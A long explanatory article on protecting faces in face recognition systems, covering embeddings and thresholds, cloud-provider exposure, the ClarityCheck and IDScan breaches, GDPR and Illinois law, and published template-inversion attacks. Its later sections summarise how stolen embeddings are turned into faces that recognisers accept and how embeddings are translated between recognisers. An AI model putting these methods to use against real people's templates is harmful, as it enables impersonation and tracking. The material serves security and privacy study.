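# Protecting Faces in Face Recognition from Leaks and Untrusted Providers

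## How face recognition works and why a leaked face cannot be replaced

Face recognition software determines whose face a photograph shows by comparing it with faces recorded earlier. Verification checks a face against one claimed identity (1:1), as when a passport gate compares a traveller with their passport photo. Identification searches for a face among many enrolled people (1:N), as when police run a suspect's picture against a database of mugshots. In the first systems, in the 1960s, a person marked points such as the pupils and the corners of the eyes by hand, and a computer compared the distances between them. Today a neural network measures the face, often on a server that belongs to someone other than the person in the picture.

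The provider who runs that server receives the picture or numbers computed from it, and usually keeps some of this data for the next comparison. If the provider is careless or curious, the person's face is exposed, and they can't replace it. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to train and run face recognition without giving the provider a usable image. Their methods apply at different stages of the process.

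### One face check, step by step

A bank customer, Anna, enrolled by sending a selfie and now wants to log in with another. The new photograph is the probe. Whatever the bank stored about her face at enrolment is her template, and the templates of all its customers form the gallery. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026) divides face recognition into capture, detection and alignment, embedding, comparison, and decision.

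An image of a surveillance scene contains about two million pixel values. A detector finds the face and marks five points on it (the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth). The software then rotates and scales the picture until those points sit in standard positions, and crops it to 112 by 112 pixels, or 12,544 in all. A neural network converts the crop into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that pictures of the same person give similar lists. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) used 512 numbers, and its larger network took 15.4 milliseconds per face. An embedding of that length takes up about 2 kilobytes, according to *City Sentinel* (2026), which describes a camera surveillance system. The embeddings of a million people would therefore take up about 2 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

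To compare two embeddings, the software treats each as an arrow in space and computes the cosine of the angle between them:

$$S = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\| \, \|y\|}$$

A value of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the system reports a match. *City Sentinel* uses a threshold of 0.35, which its developers tuned by experiment.

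Suppose embeddings have three numbers instead of 512, and Anna's template is (2, 1, 2). Her login selfie produces the embedding (2, 2, 1). Multiplying the two lists position by position and adding the results gives 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. Each arrow has length 3, because √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3, so the similarity is 8 / (3 × 3) = 0.89. The table adds three more invented probes, each submitted under Anna's name.

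| Probe | Embedding | Similarity | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, good light | (2, 2, 1) | 0.89 | accept | accept | accept |
| Anna, dark room, head turned | (4, −3, 0) | 0.33 | accept | **reject (wrong)** | **reject (wrong)** |
| A lookalike | (2, −2, 1) | 0.44 | **accept (wrong)** | **accept (wrong)** | reject |
| A stranger | (1, 2, −2) | 0.00 | reject | reject | reject |

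No threshold gets all four right, because any threshold low enough to accept a poor photograph of Anna also accepts the lookalike.

### What the threshold trades away

The false accept rate, which standards documents call the false match rate, is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly calls a match. Its counterpart is the share of true pairs that the system misses. In real systems, as in the toy example, lowering one raises the other. *Learning to Attract and Repel* (2026) reports results for a recent recogniser on IJB-C, a public benchmark of faces from photographs and video. The system recognised 97.65% of true pairs with the threshold set for one false accept in 1,000 comparisons, 96.58% at one in 10,000, and 94.83% at one in 100,000. Cutting false accepts a hundredfold slightly more than doubled the misses, a worthwhile trade for most purposes.

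In *Face Recognition*, a talk about the tests he works on at the US standards agency NIST, Patrick Grother (2026) says the system owner sets the threshold to carry out a policy. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) call for one false accept in 10,000 or better in every demographic group, and recommend missing fewer than 5% of true pairs. The condition about groups matters because one threshold gives different error rates for different people. One algorithm Grother shows has a nominal false accept rate of about one in 33,000, but it wrongly matched Polish men aged 20 to 35 about once in 16,000 comparisons and Nigerian women over 65 about once in 72.

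Identification makes false accepts far more common, because each search is many comparisons and any of them can go wrong. If *f* is the false accept rate of one comparison and the gallery holds *N* people, the chance that a search for someone who isn't enrolled returns at least one false match is

$$1 - (1 - f)^N$$

which is close to *N* × *f* as long as that product is small. The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent. Grother's example is a casino with a list of 500 known cheats and a system set to one false accept in a million. Each innocent visitor has a one in 2,000 chance of matching somebody on the list, so 10,000 visitors a day produce about five false alarms. With the same setting and a gallery of 12 million, the formula makes a false match all but certain in every search.

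The usual remedy is a higher threshold, which causes more missed matches, although Grother notes that some algorithms hold the rate of false alarms roughly constant as the gallery grows. A larger gallery also makes it harder to find the right person. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which the best wrong candidate looked more and more like the probe as the gallery grew, while the scores of true matches barely changed. Any protection method that blurs the embedding a little therefore reduces accuracy more in a search of millions of faces than in a phone unlock, and accuracy figures from 1:1 tests can understate this loss.

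### How training gives each person a vector

The network has to produce useful embeddings for people it has never processed, including Anna. It learns to do this from labelled photographs of other people. MS1MV2, the main training set used by Deng and colleagues, contains 5.8 million photographs of 85,000 people.

For training, they put one extra layer on top of the network: a table with one 512-number vector for each person in the set. For every photograph, the software measures the angle between the photograph's embedding and each vector in the table. Training then adjusts the network and the table together, so that the angle to the right person's vector shrinks and the other angles grow. Ordinary training of this kind stops pushing once the right person scores highest, which leaves neighbouring people close together. A margin loss demands a gap. ArcFace, the best-known one, adds a fixed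 angle *m* to the angle for the right person before scoring:

$$L = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{\,s\,[\cos\theta_j - \cos(\theta_y + m)]}\Big)$$

Here θ_y is the angle between the photograph's vector and the right person's vector, the θ_j are the angles to everyone else's, and *s* is a scaling constant, set to 64. Deng and colleagues found that a margin of 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees, worked best. Without the margin, a photograph 60 degrees from its own person's vector would score cos 60° = 0.5. With the margin, it scores cos 89°, or about 0.02, as if it were almost unrelated to that person. The penalty becomes small only when the photograph is much closer to its own person's vector than to anyone else's.

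The effect also appears for people outside the training set. On a standard test collection, photographs lay on average 28 degrees from the centre of their own person's cluster, while the nearest other person's centre was about 67 degrees away. Newer recognisers have overtaken ArcFace, but *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) still calls it the de facto open baseline. Changing the training method alone brings only small gains. In a comparison in *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025), ArcFace recognises 96.03% of true pairs at one false accept in 10,000, and a dozen variants and successors trained on the same photographs score between 95.81% and 96.66%.

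The extra layer is very nearly a gallery of templates for everyone whose photographs went into training. It holds one vector per person, which Deng and colleagues describe as "a kind of centre for each class", where a class is one person. In their measurements on a smaller training set of 10,000 people, each person's vector lay on average 14 degrees from the true middle of that person's embeddings, a cosine similarity of 0.97. Developers drop the layer before they deploy the network, since recognition doesn't need it, but whoever runs the training has it.

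### Why a face cannot be hashed like a password

A well-run website stores a hash of each user's password instead of the password itself. A hash is a fixed-length string that is easy to compute from the password but infeasible to turn back into it. When a user logs in, the site hashes what they typed and checks that the new hash is identical to the stored one. A thief who copies the database gets only the hashes.

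Hashing works for passwords because a user types exactly the same password every time. Hash functions are designed so that the smallest change in the input scrambles the whole output. *Biometric Template Protection for Neural-Network-based Face Recognition Systems* (Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel, 2021) points out that two captures of a face are never identical, so comparing hashed faces is practically impossible. Anna's template (2, 1, 2) and her selfie (2, 2, 1) have a similarity of 0.89, but their hashes would differ as much as those of two strangers.

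Rounding the numbers before hashing does not make the hashes match reliably. Suppose the rounding is so coarse that each of the 512 numbers has a 99% chance of rounding to the same value in both photographs. If the numbers vary independently, all 512 match with probability 0.99^512, or about 0.6%, so Anna would get in roughly once in 170 attempts. Noise-tolerant schemes avoid this problem but have others. One example is fuzzy commitment, which hashes a random codeword tied to the face instead of the face itself.

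An ordinary system therefore stores the embedding in a form it can compare. It can encrypt the database conventionally, but then it has to decrypt an embedding each time it uses one, so the server and anyone who controls it can still read the data. Software can generate an approximate picture of the face from the embedding's 512 numbers, and Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel cite work that inferred gender, race and age from embeddings.

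### A poor secret

Even perfectly secure storage would not keep a face secret. NIST says biometric characteristics "do not constitute secrets" because anyone can photograph a face or find a picture of one online. Grother rates faces as easy to obtain, from social media, weddings, conferences and company websites, whereas usable fingerprints and iris images are difficult to get.

A face also stays useful for a very long time. Grother enrolled his own 2004 portrait in a gallery with 12 million other people and searched it with ten algorithms. Photos of him taken as late as 2021 still returned the portrait as the top match, with a high score. Templates do become less reliable as people age, especially for the young, whose faces change more than adults' do. In his results, one algorithm missed 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys who had enrolled as young teenagers and were photographed again ten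 years later, but it still found about four in five of them.

A person can use a different password for every site but has only one face. Every service that uses face recognition therefore depends on the same secret, which is only as safe as the least careful service keeps it. A user can replace a leaked password, but *CryptoFace* (Ao and Boddeti, 2025) notes that biometric data is immutable, so a leaked face cannot be replaced. Some schemes let a service cancel a template and issue another from the same face, but NIST describes their availability as limited.

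### Impersonation and tracking

A leak can hurt Anna in two ways, and a defence against one may not protect her from the other. Somebody may pose as her to a system that recognises her face, or use the leaked data to recognise her elsewhere and link records that she had reason to think were separate.

Liveness checks, which standards call presentation attack detection, guard against impersonation by trying to confirm that the camera is seeing a living person and not a printed photo, a screen or a mask. Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection and liveness checks* distinguishes active checks, which ask the user to do something such as turn their head, from passive ones, which only analyse the image. NIST requires liveness checks for face recognition and recommends that fewer than 7% of impostor attempts get past them in testing. It also caps the number of failed attempts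 and accepts a face only alongside a physical device that the user holds. Under those rules, a thief with a perfect picture of Anna still has to fool the liveness check and steal her phone.

These checks can miss an attacker who bypasses the camera and feeds a recorded or generated video directly into the software. To defend against such injection attacks, a service must establish that the images come from a genuine, untampered camera. This has only recently become a routine requirement, and Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that it is new in NIST's current guidelines. Services that skip these measures remain exposed to a leaked photograph.

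Liveness checks do not prevent tracking, because tracking involves no deception for them to detect. Someone with a leaked gallery can photograph Anna in the street, compute an embedding, search the gallery for the nearest template and read any name, address or visit history stored with it. Her bank's liveness check never runs during this process, and she would pass it anyway because the face is really hers.

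Faces can be matched across different providers' databases, even though each network produces its own incompatible numbers. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) found that embeddings from different networks matched no better than chance when compared directly. After a simple linear alignment, which multiplies one set of embeddings by a fitted matrix, the systems recognised between 64% and 97% of true pairs, depending on the dataset, at a false accept rate of 1%. At that rate, a search of a million templates would return about 10,000 wrong matches, so the result does not mean that anyone can merge two national databases cleanly. But police investigators already work from a ranked list of candidates and judge the pictures by eye, and someone looking for Anna can do the same, using her age or home town to discard the wrong ones.

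## Where a hosted service exposes the face

Many companies rent their face recognition. When Anna logs in, her bank's app may send the selfie to a cloud service, which returns a similarity score for the bank to act on. Her picture is readable in several places along the way, and different people could copy it at each one.

### One selfie's path through the cloud

The app often uploads the whole photograph, including the room behind Anna and anyone else in it, because the software that finds and crops the face runs on the server. Amazon Rekognition, a widely used cloud service, accepts pictures in two ways, according to the *Amazon Rekognition FAQs*. The bank can include an image of up to 5 MB in the request, or it can save an image of up to 15 MB in S3, Amazon's file storage, and tell Rekognition where to find it. Using S3 creates a stored copy before recognition begins, and that copy normally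 stays until the bank deletes it.

The server then decodes the file into pixel values in its memory, crops the face and computes the embedding. For a moment the memory holds the photograph, the crop and the embedding together. An administrator can copy all three, and so can an attacker who has taken over the server.

Other copies can last longer. Engineers may save failed requests to diagnose errors, and backups preserve whatever was on the disk at the time. Rekognition's audit log is less of a worry, since it records actions such as creating or deleting a collection of faces. But Rekognition also connects to a service that lets customers send low-confidence results or a random sample to human reviewers.

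If Anna is enrolling, the service also adds her embedding to the template database. AWS charges $0.01 a month per 1,000 stored face vectors, or $10 a month for a million, so customers have little financial reason to delete the vectors of people who have left. Such databases do leak. The Next Web's *A “private and secure” face-search tool left 9 million photos exposed* mentions that in June 2026 the hacking group ShinyHunters published 45 GB of records from the New York arena Madison Square Garden, including face recognition data.

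The provider may also copy the picture into a training set for its next model, a practice that has led to lawsuits and regulators' orders. It may also share the picture with other companies. Amazon, for example, uses outside companies to verify some people's identities. Amazon says in *About Facial Data* that these companies may use the data only for that purpose and may not sell it or share it with anyone but Amazon. A person who declines face recognition can instead record a video of their face for an Amazon associate to review, so a stranger still sees the face. Verification companies often rent their servers, so Anna's selfie could pass through her bank, a verification company and a cloud host, although she has dealt only with the bank.

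### Why ordinary encryption leaves the image readable

AWS says it encrypts customers' content in transit and at rest. Encryption in transit protects the picture on the network, because the app encrypts it before sending it and the server decrypts it on arrival. Encryption at rest protects stored files from someone who steals a disk. Neither hides the picture from the recogniser, which has to do arithmetic on the real pixel values.

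As with a stored embedding, the server has to decrypt a picture protected by ordinary encryption before it can use it, so whoever controls the server can read the picture. The early layers of a neural network compute differences between neighbouring pixels. If two pixels have brightness 120 and 130, their difference is 10, and a small difference suggests smooth skin rather than an edge. Ordinary encryption might turn these pixels into 7 and 201. Their difference, 194, has nothing to do with the face, and an embedding computed from such numbers would be useless.

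Letting the bank hold the encryption key does not help much, because the bank has to let the provider use the key for every face check. Avoiding this requires either encryption that allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers or isolated hardware whose memory the machine's owner cannot access.

### What Amazon's terms allow

AWS's FAQ says the company may store and use submitted images to provide and maintain Rekognition and, unless the customer opts out, to improve Rekognition and Amazon's other AI technologies. AWS's *AI services opt-out policies*, in the edition for its European Sovereign Cloud, counts debugging and model training as improvement. It adds that AWS may store content for this purpose outside the region where the customer uses the service. A bank that chose a region to keep its customers' faces in one country should therefore check its opt-out setting.

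Customers opt out by setting a policy in their AWS account settings. The policy can cover a whole organisation, one unit or a single account. According to the edition AWS publishes for its Chinese regions, opting out also deletes the content a service has already collected, except what it needs to function. Customers can also ask AWS Support to delete images, though AWS warns that this may degrade the service. The FAQ's privacy answers give no time limit after which AWS automatically deletes an image.

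Only the bank can opt out. Anna has no AWS account and may not know that AWS is involved. Even if the bank opts out, AWS may still store images to run the service. AWS promises that "only authorized employees" have access, which would limit how many people can see the images, but Anna has to trust AWS to keep that promise.

### ClarityCheck: nine million pictures without a password

ClarityCheck is a US people-search site. A user uploads a photograph of someone, and the site looks for that person's name and social media profiles. In 2026 the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler found that the site kept pictures in an S3 storage area that anyone could open without a password. Ars Technica's *Reverse-lookup service exposed millions of photos of people’s faces* (2026) reports that the folders had names such as "faces" and "profiles", and that the storage address appeared in the website's public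 code.

TechRadar's *Over 9 million facial recognition images leaked in major breach* puts the leak at 9,042,977 files totalling 450.2 GB, or about 50 KB each. According to Adlam's *ClarityCheck Left 9 Million Face-Image Files Exposed*, ClarityCheck says the files included duplicates and cropped or resized copies, so they probably showed far fewer than nine million people. Some showed children, and many of the people shown may never have used the site, since it is meant for looking up somebody else.

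A separate flaw let anyone enter a name into certain ClarityCheck web addresses and get possible email addresses, phone numbers and home addresses. The reports do not link these details to the pictures, but anyone who could name a person in the pictures could have used this flaw to find out where that person lived.

ClarityCheck disputed that the pictures were "publicly exposed", arguing that a visitor needed a specific address that search engines did not list. This defence is weak because the company's own website supplied the address. The Next Web also reports that Fowler found files older than the site's stated limit of 14 days, which the company did not address in its statement. TechRadar says the company closed the storage quickly, but Malwarebytes' *9 million images of people's faces exposed by reverse lookup service* (2026) says it ignored earlier alerts and acted only when WIRED contacted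 it in July.

A password would have prevented this leak, and enforcing the 14-day limit would have reduced the damage. Encryption at rest would not have prevented it. Amazon has encrypted every new S3 file by default since January 2023, but it decrypts a file for anyone with permission to read it, and here the storage settings gave everyone permission.

Computing the embedding on the user's phone would have made more difference than any other method designed to protect faces, because ClarityCheck would have had no pictures to leak. It would still have leaked embeddings, which software can turn into approximate faces, unless the user had encrypted them with a key that ClarityCheck didn't hold. But the product might not be able to work this way, because ClarityCheck says it does not use facial recognition, and a general image search may depend on clothes and backgrounds that a face embedding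 leaves out.

### IDScan: months of stolen identity documents

IDScan, a company in Louisiana, checks identity documents for businesses such as car rental firms and cannabis shops. An employee scans a customer's driving licence, and IDScan stores the scan in its cloud to help verify later scans. Each licence shows a portrait, name and address, so the stored scans form a labelled gallery of faces.

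On 1 September 2026, journalist Brian Krebs's site KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that a criminal service called Nexus was selling scans of more than 153 million licences, as well as identity cards, travel documents and medical cards. The seller advertised documents on more than 170 million people. Krebs found six images of his own licence there, showing the front and back under ordinary, infrared and ultraviolet light. Their timestamps matched the day in June 2025 when he rented a car from Hertz, which IDScan named as a client.

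IDScan confirmed a breach three days later but told search engines not to list the notice, according to *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans* (Smalley, 2026). The current version of *Notification of Data Security Incident* (2026) says an intruder had access to part of IDScan's cloud from 4 April to 2 September 2026. IDScan says the breach may have involved data including names, contact details, birth dates and document numbers, and that it knows of no misuse. The list does not include photographs, although Krebs had seen the scans on sale.

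IDScan and the seller disagree about the size of the breach. *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the company gave Illinois a preliminary estimate of 13 to 15 million people. *IDScan Breach Filing* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that a later filing listed 13 million. Both sides could be right only if Nexus held an average of at least ten licence records per person, which is conceivable for regulars at a cannabis shop but hard to believe for people renting cars. However, Krebs ran a blank search on Nexus that returned about 11.5 million pages of roughly 15 results each, which supports the seller's count of records. IDScan has not explained its estimate.

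IDScan has also not explained how the intruder got in. Afterwards it restricted or shut down some of its APIs, the interfaces through which other companies' software requests data, "including for client accounts". Whittaker thinks this may be a clue to how the intruder got in. The seller claimed to have been stealing data for over a year, which would contradict IDScan's dates. Krebs's scan fits either account, because an intruder who got in in April 2026 could have copied an old file. But if IDScan's dates are right, the company still had the scan at least nine months after Krebs rented the car.

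Most face protection methods would have done little here. IDScan's software has to examine the real document to spot a forged licence. It can't work from an embedding of the portrait, or from an image that the user's device has disguised so that a recogniser can still match the face but a person shouldn't be able to see it. The scanner at the rental desk could have checked the document itself and uploaded only the result. Isolated hardware in the cloud could also have checked it, provided it deleted the scan afterwards. IDScan could have kept a revocable template of each portrait to recognise returning customers. A thief would then have found no pictures, but could still have stolen names and addresses.

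### What the law requires

Caesars Entertainment told Krebs that it stopped using IDScan's platform in February 2025 and had never authorised IDScan to retain its data. Privacy law in Europe and Illinois regulates this kind of relationship between a business and its provider.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a bank that decides to use face recognition is the controller, and the service that runs it for the bank is the processor. The bank needs a special legal ground, such as Anna's explicit consent, to identify her by her face. Its contract must require the processor to follow documented instructions, secure the data, get permission before using subcontractors, and delete or return the data when the service ends. A processor that uses the images for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal ground. After a breach, the processor must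 alert the bank without undue delay, and the bank generally has 72 hours to tell the regulator. If the breach puts people at high risk, the bank must tell them too, unless it had made the data unreadable to the thief, for example by encrypting it.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to tell people in writing what it collects, why and for how long, and to get a written release. The company generally needs consent to pass the data to a provider. It must destroy the data once the data has served its purpose or within three years of the company's last contact with the person, whichever comes first. These duties also apply to a provider that obtains the data, even if it never deals with the person directly. AWS asks its customers to obtain consent on its behalf and supplies sample wording. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless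 one, and since 2024 each person can recover only once, rather than for every scan. The act exempts banks covered by federal financial privacy law, so it would protect Anna at a casino but probably not at her bank.

A plain template counts as biometric data under the GDPR, which covers the results of technical processing that allow or confirm the unique identification of a person. An ordinary photograph doesn't count until someone processes it that way. Neither law mentions protected templates or disguised images, but the GDPR's definition seems to include both as long as a recogniser can still use them to pick out Anna. A provider that holds only disguised images and customer numbers might argue that they aren't personal data in its hands. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data can be personal data for a party able to identify the people, but not for a recipient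 with no reasonable means of doing so. The bank could not use that argument because it knows who its customers are.

The Illinois act covers scans of face geometry and any information based on them that a company uses to identify someone, however the company converts or stores it, so it covers protected templates. The act excludes photographs, so it might not cover a disguised image until the provider computes an embedding. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the act didn't cover numerical face signatures that could not identify anyone. That ruling is unlikely to exempt a protected template that still works for recognition.

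### Five adversaries

A method that stops one attacker may not stop another, so researchers state which adversary they assume. An honest-but-curious provider runs the agreed software and returns correct answers, but tries to learn what it can from the data it receives. A malicious provider also breaks the rules, for example by changing the software, keeping pictures it promised to delete, or lying about the result.

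An insider is an employee or contractor who misuses access that the job requires, perhaps against the provider's wishes. A database thief copies what the provider has stored. Researchers usually assume a single theft, but the IDScan intruder had access for months and could have collected new scans as they arrived, which makes such a thief more like an insider.

A dishonest client can misuse the service's normal interface, for example by uploading a stranger's photograph to identify them. The client can also send many slightly different pictures and learn about a stored template from how the scores change.

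The table shows what each adversary can get from an ordinary service that encrypts data only in transit and at rest. The last row covers a provider, insider or thief at the subcontractor.

| Exposure point | Honest-but-curious provider | Malicious provider | Insider | Database thief | Dishonest client |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | Whole photograph on arrival | Same, and can request extra photographs | Photograph, with access to the receiving server | Nothing | Chooses whose face to submit |
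| Server memory | Photograph, crop and embedding | Same, and can secretly save them | Same, with administrator rights | Nothing, unless the thief also controls the server | Only the returned result |
| Logs and retained copies | Whatever the terms let it keep | Pictures it promised to delete | Files the job gives access to | Stored pictures, if unencrypted or if the thief can get them decrypted | Other people's pictures, if access controls fail |
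| Template database | Every template | Same, and can search them for other purposes | Templates the job gives access to | Every template, under the same condition | Scores or matches, one query at a time |
| Training set | Pictures the terms allow | Also those of customers who opted out | Pictures, with access to the training files | Stored training pictures, under the same condition | Nothing directly |
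| Subcontractor | Whatever the first provider sends | Same, and can pass it on | Data the job gives access to | Whatever the subcontractor has stored | Same as at the first provider, if it can send queries |

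## Rebuilding a face from its embedding

Many services keep embeddings and delete the photographs, partly because the law encourages it. The GDPR requires companies to hold no more personal data than they need, and *LBFTI* (Shen, Gan and Xia, 2026) cites a Chinese rule from 2025 that generally forbids storing raw face images without the person's separate consent. An embedding leaves out the room behind Anna and anyone standing next to her, but a thief who copies her 512 numbers can use them to generate a realistic picture that face recognition systems accept as Anna. Researchers call this template inversion.

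### How template inversion works

A colour crop of 112 by 112 pixels contains 37,632 values, far more than the 512 in the embedding, so the original picture can't be recovered exactly. But many different pictures give almost the same embedding, and the attacker needs only one that looks like a face.

The attacker starts with a stolen embedding and a way to run the recogniser that produced it, for example by buying the vendor's software. They don't need to know how the network works inside. They download public photographs of other people, compute an embedding for each, and keep the pairs. Then they train a second network, the generator, to produce the picture from the embedding. If *f* is the recogniser, *g* the generator and *R* a measure of how much two pictures differ, training looks for the *g* that minimises the average of

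$$R\big(x,\; g(f(x))\big)$$

over the public photographs *x*. Finally, the attacker feeds Anna's embedding into the trained generator.

*On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates* (Mai, Cao and colleagues, 2017) was the first systematic study of this attack on neural embeddings. The researchers attacked FaceNet, an older recogniser with 128-number embeddings. Their generator turned an embedding into a picture in six stages, growing it from a 5 by 5 grid to 160 by 160 pixels. Public collections contained too few different people to train the generator well, so they first trained another network to invent faces and used those as training data. Comparing pictures pixel by pixel penalised the generator for missing details that the embedding hardly contains, such as the lighting, so they finished the training with a perceptual loss, which compares the textures and shapes that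 an image recognition network detects in the two pictures.

They tested the attack on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), which has 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people, with the threshold set for one false accept in 1,000. Of the rebuilt faces, 95.20% matched the photograph the embedding came from, but only 58.05% matched a different photograph of the same person. The first figure matters most to a thief who wants to log in to the service that leaked the embedding, since that service still compares new faces with it. The second better indicates how well a rebuilt face would work elsewhere.

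### Arc2Face: an embedding in place of a text prompt

Newer attacks use diffusion models, which generate a picture by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model, follows a text prompt. In *Arc2Face*, Paraperas Papantoniou, Lattas and colleagues (2024) adapted it to follow an ArcFace embedding instead.

Arc2Face always uses the same prompt, "photo of a person", with a placeholder word before "person". The software converts each word of a prompt into a list of 768 numbers. Arc2Face replaces the placeholder's list with the 512 numbers of the embedding, padded with zeros. Because the rest of the prompt never changes, the model learns during training to rely only on the embedding for guidance.

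Rebuilding faces this way took a great deal of training data. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained on FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 portraits, often produced faces that did not resemble the person. The final model learned mainly from 21 million photographs of about a million people, which the researchers had first sharpened and enlarged with other software. In a test on 500 faces it had not been trained on, the generated pictures had an average similarity of 0.74 to the embedding they came from and 0.37 to the closest picture in the training data, so the model was generating new faces rather than returning memorised ones.

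Paraperas Papantoniou and colleagues built Arc2Face for uses such as entertainment and synthetic training data, and released it publicly. An attacker can now skip training the generator, the most resource-intensive step. The remaining obstacle is that Arc2Face works only with embeddings from one recogniser.

### Translating between recognisers

Two recognisers can arrange faces in much the same way but use different coordinates. Suppose a second recogniser turns every embedding (*a*, *b*, *c*) from the first into (*c*, −*a*, −*b*). Anna's template (2, 1, 2) becomes (2, −2, −1). The similarity between the two versions is 0, so they seem to belong to different people. But her selfie (2, 2, 1) becomes (1, −2, −2), and its similarity to her new template is still 0.89. Anyone who works out the rule can convert every embedding from one system to the other.

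In real systems, the rule is a matrix of 512 by 512 numbers, and the attacker estimates it by running the same public photographs through both recognisers. Let *X* and *Y* hold the two sets of embeddings, one photograph per row, after subtracting each set's average. If the attacker allows only rotations and reflections, the best matrix *W* has an exact solution:

$$\min_{W^\top W = I} \|XW - Y\|^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad W = UV^\top, \quad \text{where } X^\top Y = U\Sigma V^\top$$

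The last equation is a singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorization that any numerical software can compute. Without the restriction to rotations, the problem becomes ordinary linear regression, and the fitted map can also stretch and skew the space.

*Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* tested both kinds of matrix. Fitted on posed frontal photographs and used on LFW, they ranked the right person first in about 95% of searches across three pairs of face recognisers. Nonlinear mappings added little. The paper attributes these results to networks trained to tell people apart arriving at nearly the same arrangement of faces. This weakens an earlier proposal to cancel leaked templates by retraining the recogniser, since a thief who can run both versions could translate the old templates into the new space.

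Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel (2024), in *Face Reconstruction from Face Embeddings using Adapter to a Face Foundation Model*, used such a matrix to translate embeddings from six recognisers into the kind Arc2Face accepts. After a third of a second of training on 500 photographs, 89.3% of the faces rebuilt from ArcFace embeddings passed on LFW. With 10,000 photographs and six seconds, 95.7% passed. The ArcFace model they tested was trained separately from the one Arc2Face uses, on different photographs. A provider therefore can't rely on limiting how many pictures a customer may submit, since 500 would look like ordinary use.

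Keeping the recogniser private would make the attack harder, provided it also never returns embeddings to customers. This might not be enough if the leaked gallery includes names. A thief could find photographs of several hundred of those people online, run them through Arc2Face's own recogniser, and pair the resulting embeddings with the stolen ones. The pairs would match less closely because each person's two embeddings would come from different photographs. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues did not test this approach.

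### How often the rebuilt faces pass

The table shows how often each recogniser accepted real photographs and rebuilt faces on LFW in the experiments by Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues. Every threshold allows one false accept in 1,000.

| Recogniser under attack | Real photographs | Faces rebuilt from its own embeddings | Faces rebuilt from ArcFace embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 96.4% | 95.7% | – |
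| ElasticFace | 94.7% | 93.2% | 92.4% |
| Swin | 87.8% | 88.4% | 86.7% |
| HRNet | 78.4% | 80.7% | 76.2% |
| AttentionNet | 72.8% | 78.7% | 73.4% |
| RepVGG | 58.1% | 67.1% | 52.5% |

The rebuilt faces were accepted about as often as real photographs. The recognisers with low figures near the bottom also rejected many genuine users, so those figures don't show that they are safe. Four systems accepted faces rebuilt from their own embeddings more often than real photographs. One likely reason is that the attacker works from the stored template, whereas a genuine user's new photograph differs from the enrolled one in lighting and pose.

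The attack was less successful on AgeDB, which contains pictures of famous people at different ages. There, ArcFace accepted 86.4% of the faces rebuilt from its own embeddings, compared with 98.1% of real photographs.

In *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (February 2026), Han, Li and Denzler describe a similar attack with a different generator. Their attacker has a stolen embedding and a public photo collection, and can submit pictures to the recogniser that produced the embedding and receive embeddings back. The generator is IPA-FaceID, another add-on for Stable Diffusion, which takes an embedding and a text prompt. They always used the prompt "front portrait of a person". To translate the embeddings, they trained a small three-layer Kolmogorov-Arnold network on 90% of FFHQ. This type of network learns a curve for each connection instead of a single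 weight.

They attacked two ordinary recognisers, IRSE50 and IR152, using 1,000 celebrity portraits, and generated five pictures from each embedding. They then submitted the pictures to four other recognisers:

| Source of the embedding | MobileFace | ElasticFace | GhostFaceNet | ArcFace | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRSE50 | 99.2% | 93.8% | 65.7% | 76.1% | 83.7% |
| IR152 | 95.0% | 85.2% | 58.4% | 70.3% | 77.2% |

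Without the translation step, the averages were 7.5% and 6.2%. These tests used a lenient threshold of one false accept in 100, so the success rates would be lower at a bank that followed NIST's limit of one in 10,000. Han and colleagues did not report how often the faces passed the recogniser that produced the embedding, which is usually easier to fool. For 500 small LFW photographs, the average for IRSE50 fell to 63.3%. The attack also worked on recognisers that receive disguised images.

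The more elaborate translation network may have been unnecessary. It beat a conventional three-layer network by 2.2 percentage points for IRSE50 and 5.8 for IR152, but Han and colleagues did not compare it with a single matrix.

They also considered a provider that splits each embedding across several servers, so that a thief gets only part of it. When they replaced the missing numbers with zeros, the attack still succeeded 32.5% of the time with less than 30% of the embedding, as judged by ArcFace. Splitting an embedding into plain pieces is therefore weak protection. Secret sharing avoids the problem because each piece looks random by itself.

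In most of these tests, the researchers fed the picture directly into the recogniser, as in an injection attack. A thief who had to hold a printout up to a camera would also face a liveness check. Han and colleagues ran their pictures through one program that detects fake faces. It easily rejected the blurry pictures from an older generator, but the diffusion pictures passed more often because they were more realistic.

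### When the service returns only a score

A dishonest client may be able to rebuild a face without stealing its embedding. Some services report how similar a submitted picture is to an enrolled person, and *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) showed that these scores are enough to rebuild the person's face.

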